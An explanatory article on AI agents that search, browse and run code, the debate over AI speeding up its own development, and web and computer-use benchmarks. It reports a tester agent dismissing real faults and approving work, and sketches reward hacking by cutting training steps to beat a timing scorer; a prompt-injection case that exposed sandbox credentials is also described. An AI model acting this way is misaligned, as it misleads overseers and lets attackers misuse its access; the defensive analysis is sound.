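# AI agents that browse the web and run code, and the evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development

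## AI agents and the claim that AI speeds up its own development

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software to search the web, operate a browser, or write and run code. Since 2025 AI companies have used agents to help build their next models. Some researchers, and some of the companies, think this makes AI progress feed on itself, because each better model speeds up work on the next. The strong version of this idea is usually called recursive self-improvement, and by late 2026 it had reached heads of government. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI models, wrote to the prime minister that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A month earlier, Sarma,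 Steratore and colleagues (2026) were more reserved in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but they knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successor, and they thought it unclear how much faster the work now goes.

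### Models, agents and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model, developers run a program that repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

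On its own, a model only produces text. In an agent, the model chooses an action, a program outside the model carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before its next choice. This loop is important for research because code rarely runs correctly the first time, and an agent can read the error message and try again.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Companies can increase it by buying more chips or running them for longer. They can also get more out of each calculation with a better network design, cleaner data or a better training procedure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's method needed 300 units of compute and this year's reaches the same level with 100, algorithmic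 efficiency has tripled. The paper uses the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

The economists cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process, as opposed to text prediction alone. They add that nobody outside the companies knows well how much compute the models since 2024 have used. The quantity that AI is supposed to be speeding up is therefore poorly measured, which makes any change in its pace hard to see.

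### How a company builds a model

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work by the two main jobs at an AI company. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The jobs overlap, and both are part of every stage of building a model.

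To build a model, developers first collect text and code, discard what is useless, and increasingly generate new material. Models already do much of the sorting. Toner and colleagues describe how language models are used as judges to filter training data at massive scale. Other parts of the job seem less suited to agents. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

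Agents also work on training code and the systems that spread a training run over many chips. They seem most useful here, because they can quickly find out whether a program runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to the company's model, Claude, with little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The company chose this example of its own product, so it is weak evidence about the average task.

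Pretraining is the long training run in which the model learns to predict text. Most of the labour comes beforehand, in small experiments that developers use to decide what goes into the main run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Someone also has to watch for faults during a run, which agents now do fairly well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that agents succeeded on 79% of checks of training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Both kinds of task are engineering, so the claim that "AI can do the engineering" is too broad.

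After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires large numbers of practice environments, each with a task and a way of scoring it. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have built himself. But a model can learn to exploit a carelessly designed scorer, so a person or an automated system ought to check the scorer in each new environment.

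The next step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and whether it does anything dangerous. An agent can run the tests and grade many of the answers. Deciding what to test is harder to delegate, and Toner and colleagues list benchmark design among the scientists' tasks.

The highest-level part of research is choosing a direction, which means deciding which problems to work on, which results to believe and when to drop an approach. Researchers call this skill research taste. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A central question in the debate is how much this human part matters. A sceptic can say that it is the part that counts and that everything else is assistance. Anthropic answers that ideas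 on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists mostly of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, an agent with mediocre taste could still do most of the work that advances the field. But the company concedes that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce good research judgement.

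### Four claims that people run together

Discussions of AI building AI tend to slide between four statements:

- **Help:** AI does part of the work of building AI.
- **Speed-up:** because of that help, AI capabilities improve faster than they did in an earlier period.
- **Full automation:** AI does all of the work, and people do none.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** progress keeps getting faster even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stop growing.

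A hypothetical laboratory shows how they differ. With a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, it takes twelve weeks to double its algorithmic efficiency. People spend two weeks deciding what to try and four weeks writing the code, and the experiments then occupy the chips for six weeks.

Suppose agents cut the coding from four weeks to one, but the laboratory has used up its easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes nine weeks of experiments instead of six. With two weeks of other work unchanged, the total is still twelve weeks. It would have been fifteen without agents, so they helped, but progress did not speed up. An outsider who tracked only the pace of progress would conclude that nothing had changed.

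If ideas have not become harder to find and the experiments still take six weeks, the total falls to nine weeks, and progress is a third faster than before. People still choose every experiment, so this is a speed-up without full automation. It is much smaller than the fourfold speed-up in coding because the other eight weeks of work did not change. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic reports that it encountered this limit when its engineers began to produce code faster than their colleagues could review it.

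If agents also do the choosing, and do both jobs in almost no time, a doubling takes six weeks, all of it chip time. If ideas then get harder to find, the next doublings take seven weeks, then eight, then nine, so full automation produces one jump and then progress slows down.

For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling has to improve the agents' choice of experiments by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty, so that the doublings take six weeks, then five, then four. If people still took two weeks over each choice, the doublings would take eight, seven and six weeks. Progress would still be speeding up with the same staff and chips, though the two weeks of deliberation would limit how much faster it could get. Full automation is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and at least for a while it isn't necessary either.

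Arguments about AI progress often skip one of these steps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*, 2026) that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works so much more quickly than people do. In the imaginary laboratory, this is true of the coding but not of the six weeks of chip time. Anthropic writes that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, its evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because each researcher now steers far more work than before. That supports a speed-up but doesn't establish that the gains compound, which would also require each new model to speed up the work on the next one.

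### From Good to the current definitions

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and contemporary of Alan Turing, made the classic version of the argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", he concluded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, extended the argument in 2001 and 2008. Cunningham and colleagues could not establish where the phrase "recursive self-improvement" comes from, but they credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it and think he plausibly coined it. Weng's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also traces the idea from Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to Yudkowsky's account of a feedback loop in which an AI uses its own intelligence to improve itself.

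The phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't specify what improves. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, separates a "hard" version from an "easy" one. In the hard version, an AI rebuilds itself, for example by replacing part of its network design, and keeps its memories and goals. In the easy version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. Most of the recent debate concerns the easy version, often with very large numbers of AIs doing the research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (September 2025) describes the work of Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought, who considers a company that runs thousands or millions of copies of an AI as good as a top scientist. He puts the number of people now behind the biggest innovations in the "double digits".

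In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", a definition that much of the later discussion uses. They add that "we are not there yet". The AI Security Institute's primer defines it similarly, as the full automation of AI research with no need for human intervention. Others use the term far more loosely. The programmer Willison (2026) uses it to mean AI systems helping to train their successors, and OpenAI has written of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in present systems (quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*). Under Willison's definition there is little to dispute, since people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times. Under Favaro and Clark's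 definition, "early signs" can only mean progress towards something that has not happened.

In September 2026, Cunningham and his eight co-authors found the usage so inconsistent that they built their analysis on other terms. Two of them, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, explained in a note on its site (METR (2026)) that they are interested in the subject because they want to forecast how capable AI will become. For that purpose, the pace of progress matters more than who does the work. The economists call AI research automatable once AI can make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, even if companies go on employing people. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in labour, compute or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in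 which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

Favaro and Clark define their term by the absence of people, whereas the economists look at how the rate of progress changes when inputs stay fixed. An AI that designed its successor alone, but with a smaller gain each time, would meet Favaro and Clark's definition and fail the economists' one. If a company's staff still chose the experiments, but each model sped up work on the next by more than the previous model had, the company would meet only the economists' definition. Good was therefore wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. As Cunningham and colleagues observe, better machines may design better machines without causing an explosion if ideas become harder to find or another input, such as chips or data, runs short.

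### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Standard tests show whether an agent can finish a well-defined task, which is evidence about whether AI can help. Demonstrations, in which researchers hand an agent a whole project, show what is possible at least once and how much people had to set up beforehand. Experiments that give AI tools to some programmers and withhold them from others can measure uplift, the change in a person's output that the tools cause. Company records describe research inside the leading laboratories, but Toner and colleagues call such releases patchy and voluntary, and the companies have products to sell. Measurements by outsiders can show whether capabilities are rising faster than before, though more chips and staff could also cause a faster rise. Economists use all these kinds of evidence to model whether the loop would keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham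 and colleagues roughly calculate that it is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening. Toner and colleagues think more data may not end the argument, because people who expect rapid acceleration and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same new figures differently.

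## How an agent searches, browses and runs code

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a small training script without making the resulting model worse. The script takes 400 seconds to train a toy language model in 1,000 steps. The finished model has a loss, or average prediction error, of 3.20 on text it did not train on.

To open this script or time it, the model needs a program around it, called a harness, that turns some of its text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in enough detail to follow the example through it.

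### The loop

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. It contains general instructions, a list of tools with the format for requesting each one, the limits on which files the agent may change, and the folder it is working in. The engineer's request comes last. The model then writes either a message to the engineer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its settings. For example, the Codex tool for running commands takes the command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

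In the example, the model first calls a tool to read the script. The harness runs the call, adds it and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. The model's next call runs 100 steps with a timer, and the output shows that they took 40 seconds. The loop repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, or until the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before it answers.

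The model's weights don't change during the task, so whatever the agent has learned about the script exists only in the prompt and in any files it has written. Processing the growing prompt at every step also takes a lot of computation. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the harness sends about 5 million tokens over 100 steps, although only 100,000 are new. Codex keeps the old prompt unchanged at the start of each new one so that OpenAI's servers can reuse the earlier calculations. The computation then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square.

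Most of this design dates from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress. It had to reply with one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command, collected enough quotations or reached its limit of at most 100 actions. A badly formed command did nothing but still counted towards the limit.

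*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added written reasoning between the actions. A ReAct agent chooses each step from *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions it can take in the outside world and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language. Choosing from *L* produces a "thought", which has no outside effect but becomes part of the text that the next choice depends on. In a text-based game about household tasks, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained on many examples of the game.

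The results were weaker on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for actions without reasoning and 29.4% for reasoning without access to Wikipedia. Looking things up mainly changed how the model failed. In a sample of wrong answers, 56% of those from reasoning alone involved invented facts, and none of ReAct's did. ReAct failed more often because of faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating the same step, or because a search found nothing useful.

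*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. It attributes them to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and reports that replacing words with synonyms could disrupt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an account of how models plan. It is less damaging to the loop, because ReAct's models had to learn the procedure from a few examples, while developers now train models to work this way.

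### Four ways to reach the web

The agent in the example measures the script more closely and finds that each step takes 0.40 seconds, including 0.22 seconds spent waiting for data. It therefore needs to look up how the script's software library can prepare data in the background. An agent can do this in several ways, each of which misses some information.

| Method | What the model receives | What it loses |
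|---|---|---|
| Search interface | Titles, short extracts and links | Everything outside the extracts, and pages that the search engine ranks low |
| Page text | The words on the page, with labelled links | Layout, pictures, charts and many interactive controls |
| Page structure | A list of headings, links, buttons and form fields | Visual arrangement, text inside images, and controls without labels |
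| Screenshots with mouse coordinates | A picture of the screen, to which the model replies with a point to click or text to type | Anything off the screen, some small print, and accuracy in clicking |

Yao and colleagues used a deliberately weak search interface that returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, while WebGPT used page text. Page structure is better for filling in forms because the model can name a button instead of guessing its position, but the list of elements on a complicated page can take up a large part of the prompt. Screenshots work with almost any program that has a window, but they are slow because the agent usually needs a new one after each action to see the result.

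A harness can give a model more than one way to view its environment. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry in a contest for agents that play puzzle games. The entry's model chose, as needed, whether to view the board as an image, view it as a grid of characters, or zoom in on a region. For AI research, page text is probably enough most of the time, except for charts, because the material is largely documentation, papers and code.

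The agent also has to choose which pages to trust. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that testers noticed the company's early research agents consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. In the example, the agent opens the library's own documentation and finds that several "worker" processes can load data while the chip computes. If the page were wrong, the agent would probably find out when it ran the code, but an agent summarising literature has no comparable check.

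### Running code and reading the result

Agents normally run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from a bad command. The Codex sandbox restricts which folders the agent can write to and whether it can use the network. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so any other tools users connect must enforce their own limits.

Isolation also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept access credentials in the same environment as the code Claude wrote. An injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its environment, and the attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic later moved the credentials out of reach of code in the sandbox.

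With the documentation in its prompt, the agent edits the script to use eight workers and runs it. The script crashes with an error message showing that the machine has run out of shared memory. The harness adds the message to the prompt, and the model then reduces the number of workers to two. This time the script runs at 0.20 seconds a step, twice as fast as before.

The agent then tries storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which cuts the time to 0.13 seconds a step. But when it trains the model for the full 1,000 steps, the loss is 3.41 instead of 3.20. It restores the previous version, runs that in full, and reports a time of 200 seconds with a loss of 3.20.

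The crash would have been hard to miss, but the second failure looked like a success until the agent measured the loss. If the engineer had asked only for speed, that mistake would have stayed in the script. The agent could correct both failures because running the script gave it results that didn't depend on its own opinion of its work. A model that proposes many wrong edits can still end up with a good script if running it reliably exposes the wrong ones.

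Agents can also write their own checks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model played puzzle games with access to a code sandbox. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find a route, added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and used another script to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This is close to what a researcher does with a simulation, although the game has fixed rules and shows the result of each move immediately.

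### Working for hours

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. A long task can exceed it. Even within the window, models tend to recall information less accurately as the prompt gets longer, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the Transformer design, which relates every token to every other, and partly to the scarcity of very long texts in training.

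The problem may be fading. Willison cites OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at finding eight items planted in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. But finding planted items is easier than noticing that a decision from three hours ago conflicts with the current one.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the harness replaces it with the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, drops old tool output, and carries over the five most recently opened files. A poor summary can omit a detail that the agent needs much later. If the summary in the training-script example left out that 16-bit numbers had raised the loss, the agent might try them again. *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore describes a complete log, stored outside the context window, from which the harness can retrieve earlier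 events.

Agents can also write notes to files and read them later. This allows a full reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and continues the job from the notes. An engineer at Anthropic found that resets were necessary with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Another way to save space in the context is to let the model write code that makes a series of tool calls. Only the result that matters then goes back to the model, according to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026).

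For larger jobs, a lead agent can divide the work among sub-agents, each with its own context window. A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a version of its research system with a lead agent and sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research test. However, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use more tokens, so the result doesn't show how much dividing the work contributed.

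Delegation also created new errors. When sub-agents were given a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In 2025 Anthropic considered most programming tasks a poor fit for delegation, because fewer of their parts can be done independently. For example, the agent working on the training script could not sensibly choose the number of workers until it knew which parts were slow.

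Results from 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, showed how much these arrangements matter. The test's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's own features.

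NVIDIA claims a still larger gain for its own agent system, from 30% to 100% with Claude Opus 5. This evidence suggests that a score reflects both the model and its harness. Someone who compares scores from different years without checking the harness may credit the model with an improvement in the software around it. The distinction matters less for the pace of AI development, since better harnesses are progress too, and they are ordinary software that agents can help write or even rewrite for themselves.

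Harnesses can also get simpler as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up its work early, so the resets that Anthropic had built for its predecessor became useless. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its own programming tests. Training had apparently made much of that guidance unnecessary.

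### Training on tasks that a program can score

GPT-3 hadn't learned the format of the browser's commands in pretraining, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people who answered questions with the same browser, and trained the model to imitate them. They also asked people to choose between two answers about 21,500 times, and used most of those choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

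Human judgements are slow to collect, so a program that scores attempts is a great advantage. Yao and colleagues took an early step towards this by training smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached the correct answer. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights did better than one with 62 billion that had only examples in its prompt. The method requires known correct answers, but people don't have to write out the steps.

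Reinforcement learning also makes use of the failures. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The training program then changes the weights in proportion to

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attemptᵢ),

where rᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, r̄ is the average score, and p is the probability that the model gave to the reasoning and tool calls in that attempt. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. The update makes text from the successful attempts more likely and text from the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need tasks of intermediate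 difficulty.

The score usually comes at the end of an attempt, and in this simple version it applies equally to every step, including the pointless ones. Over many tasks, training still strengthens habits that tend to precede success, even if no person ever demonstrated them. These might include rereading an error message or running the tests before finishing.

If the speed-up task were used to train an agent and scored only on running time, the agent could halve that time by training the toy model for 500 steps instead of 1,000. Researchers call this reward hacking, and reinforcement learning would make it more common. A better scorer would count the steps, measure the loss on text the agent cannot read, and time the run independently.

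This kind of training therefore favours work that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a calculation. A scorer for whether a research question was worth asking is much harder to write, because the answer may take months and people may still disagree about it. This is a reason to expect agents to improve faster at research engineering than at choosing what to research, although skills from one may carry over to the other.

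### How errors compound

An agent has many chances to go wrong in a long task. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, the chance of finishing correctly is *p*ⁿ. For a 100-step task, that chance is about 37% if each step is 99% reliable and about 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable.

The same formula gives an agent a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and about 693 steps if each step is 99.9% reliable. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so a rapid rise in the length of tasks that agents complete could come from steadily fewer errors, without any new kind of ability.

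An agent that notices and repairs errors can do much better than the first calculation suggests. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *c* is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, the chance of success over *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, repairing half of the errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, as would cutting the error rate at each step to 0.1%.

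How soon the agent finds an error also matters. If a perfect test comes only at the end of the 100 steps, and the agent starts over each time it fails, it will need about 273 steps on average. If it can test and save its work after every ten steps, it repeats only the last ten after a failure, and the average falls to about 111. Anthropic's research system saves its progress so that it can resume from the point of failure. When an agent's sandbox crashes in Anthropic's managed service, the harness passes the crash to Claude as a failed tool call, and Claude can try again in a new sandbox.

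The formula is too pessimistic because many steps don't matter much. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake on every attempt, in which case retrying doesn't help. Catching errors also requires a reliable check, and models often grade their own work leniently.

The Anthropic engineer who worked on resets ran into this leniency when he built a harness for making whole applications. He used a separate agent to test the running program by clicking through it as a user would. In early runs the tester found genuine faults, then dismissed them and approved the work. It became useful after several rounds of changes to its instructions. In one comparison, a single agent built a video-game maker in which the characters did not respond to the controls. The version with a planner and a tester produced a game he could play, but cost more than 20 times as much.

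## Tests of web research and computer use

To test an agent, researchers need a task, an environment to run it in, and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. For web research and computer use, judging success is the hardest part. Websites change from week to week, an agent can fill in nine fields of a form correctly and get the tenth wrong, and a research report may contain a hundred separate claims.

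### BrowseComp

The simplest way to make web research easy to score is to ask only questions with short answers. BrowseComp, a test from 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. An invented example in its style is: "Which novel by a university chemist won a regional prize in the year the author's sister competed at the Olympics?" No website is likely to list novels that way, so an agent has to search in stages, perhaps starting from athletes or prizewinners, and discard most of the candidates. A person could check a proposed title against these conditions fairly quickly, and the scorer only has to compare it with a stored answer.

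People wrote the test's questions, and its designers confirmed that neither ChatGPT with browsing nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve them, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). By September 2026 agents could answer more than 90% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 91.5% for Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no human score in its table. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the top score may now be higher.

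These scores are good evidence that agents can find an obscure fact from a precise description. AI researchers need this ability when they look for an earlier paper that tried a particular method. But a BrowseComp question specifies what to look for and is known to have an answer, which a researcher usually can't count on.

### When the answers are online

An agent with access to the web may also find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of this problem. In the mildest, the search results include a site that hosts the test. In the second, which is more serious, the agent opens a page containing the question or the passage it came from. In the worst, the page contains both the question and the answer.

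Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical questions and examined the pages it found. On MedMCQA, an older set of examination questions, the agent found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right 97.5% of the time when it found a page with the answer, compared with 84.4% when it found only a site likely to host the test. If that gap held for every question whose answer it found, the leaked answers would add about three percentage points to the total score. The largest inflation the researchers reported was 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

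The effect on MedMCQA is modest because the agent would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. On a test that agents usually fail, the same share of leaked answers could raise the score far more. The leak counts may also be too low, since on one set the automatic detector found only 83% of the leaks that people identified. Commercial products have the same problem. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical set.

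Wang and colleagues did not measure leaks on BrowseComp, but the test is public, and a leak that raised a score by one point would have a larger effect than the gap between Astra and Opus 5. Blocking the sites that host a test helps only partly, because forums and exam-preparation sites copy the questions. The researchers recommend private or newly generated questions, isolated environments, and search records that outsiders can inspect.

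### Tasks on live websites

Many web tasks end in a booking, a completed form or a filtered list rather than a short answer. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 such tasks on 136 real websites. A typical task would be to find a restaurant in a particular town with at least a certain rating. The agent starts on a given site and may not use Google, because the researchers wanted to isolate its ability to navigate.

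Researchers built the new test because they distrusted the success rates of close to 90% that developers were reporting on WebVoyager, an earlier test limited to 15 websites. To see how hard WebVoyager was, they wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the links to look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new test.

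At least two people judged each run on Online-Mind2Web from the agent's actions and screenshots. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while four other agents succeeded on about 30%. The human baseline is the number of steps a person took on each task, which the researchers also used to rate the task's difficulty. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the person. More than half of its errors were in filtering and sorting, such as using an incorrect price range.

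Human judging is slow, so the researchers also built an automatic judge. It uses a language model to list what the task requires, pick out the relevant screenshots and decide whether the agent succeeded. For Operator, one version of the judge gave a success rate of 58.3%, close to the 61.3% from human judges. But its verdict differed from theirs on about 49 of the 300 runs, and the rates were close because the mistakes in each direction mostly cancelled out. The judge is therefore much better at ranking agents than at deciding whether a particular run succeeded, which is a drawback if developers use it to score attempts in reinforcement learning.

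Tests on live websites also go out of date. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, published in 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions.

Later results are hard to compare with Operator's 61.3%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 42.3%, from GPT-5. Its runs paired models with two harnesses written for web tasks, whereas Operator was a finished product, so the lower score doesn't mean agents got worse. The harness also had a large effect on cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577 with one harness and 36.7% for $246 with the other. OpenAI reported only that GPT-6 Astra, with an updated harness, completed Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol setup. Operator's success rate is the highest of these, but it dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

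### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

OSWorld tests agents on a desktop computer. The jobs in the original version take a person about two minutes, and the best agents now complete most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 83.4% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The same month, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 108 much longer jobs, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The new version uses its own copies of services such as email, banking and team chat, so the sites don't change unexpectedly and a program can inspect their final state.

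In one task the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's reimbursement rules, works out the amount from receipts and bank charges, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, who is simulated by another language model. Finally, it has to check the claim and submit it through an old-fashioned web portal.

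Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, such as whether a field contains the right value. Programs do most of the checking, and language models grade about 12% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested another agent system on the same tasks, defines the two usual ways of reporting results. Full completion counts a task only if the agent earns every point, while the partial score averages the share of points earned across all tasks. The results below come from Yuan and colleagues (June) and OpenAI (September).

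| Model | Tasks | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All 108, June release | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 108, June release | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline set, August release | 72.6% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline set, August release | 70.2% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline set, August release | 65.7% | Not given |

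Opus 4.8's 20.6% is the share of tasks it finished perfectly, while Astra's 72.6%, from three months later, is an average of partial credit, so the two figures don't show a more than threefold improvement. Astra's full-completion rate could be anywhere from zero, if it earned 72.6% of the points on every task, to 72.6%, if it finished that share of the tasks perfectly and earned nothing on the rest.

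In the June results, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but finished far fewer tasks, so partial scores can't be converted into full-completion rates. Comparing Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% with Astra's 72.6% is fairer, but Astra's result comes from a later release and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The best full-completion rate, 20.6%, probably understates what agents could do by late 2026, since newer models have higher partial scores.

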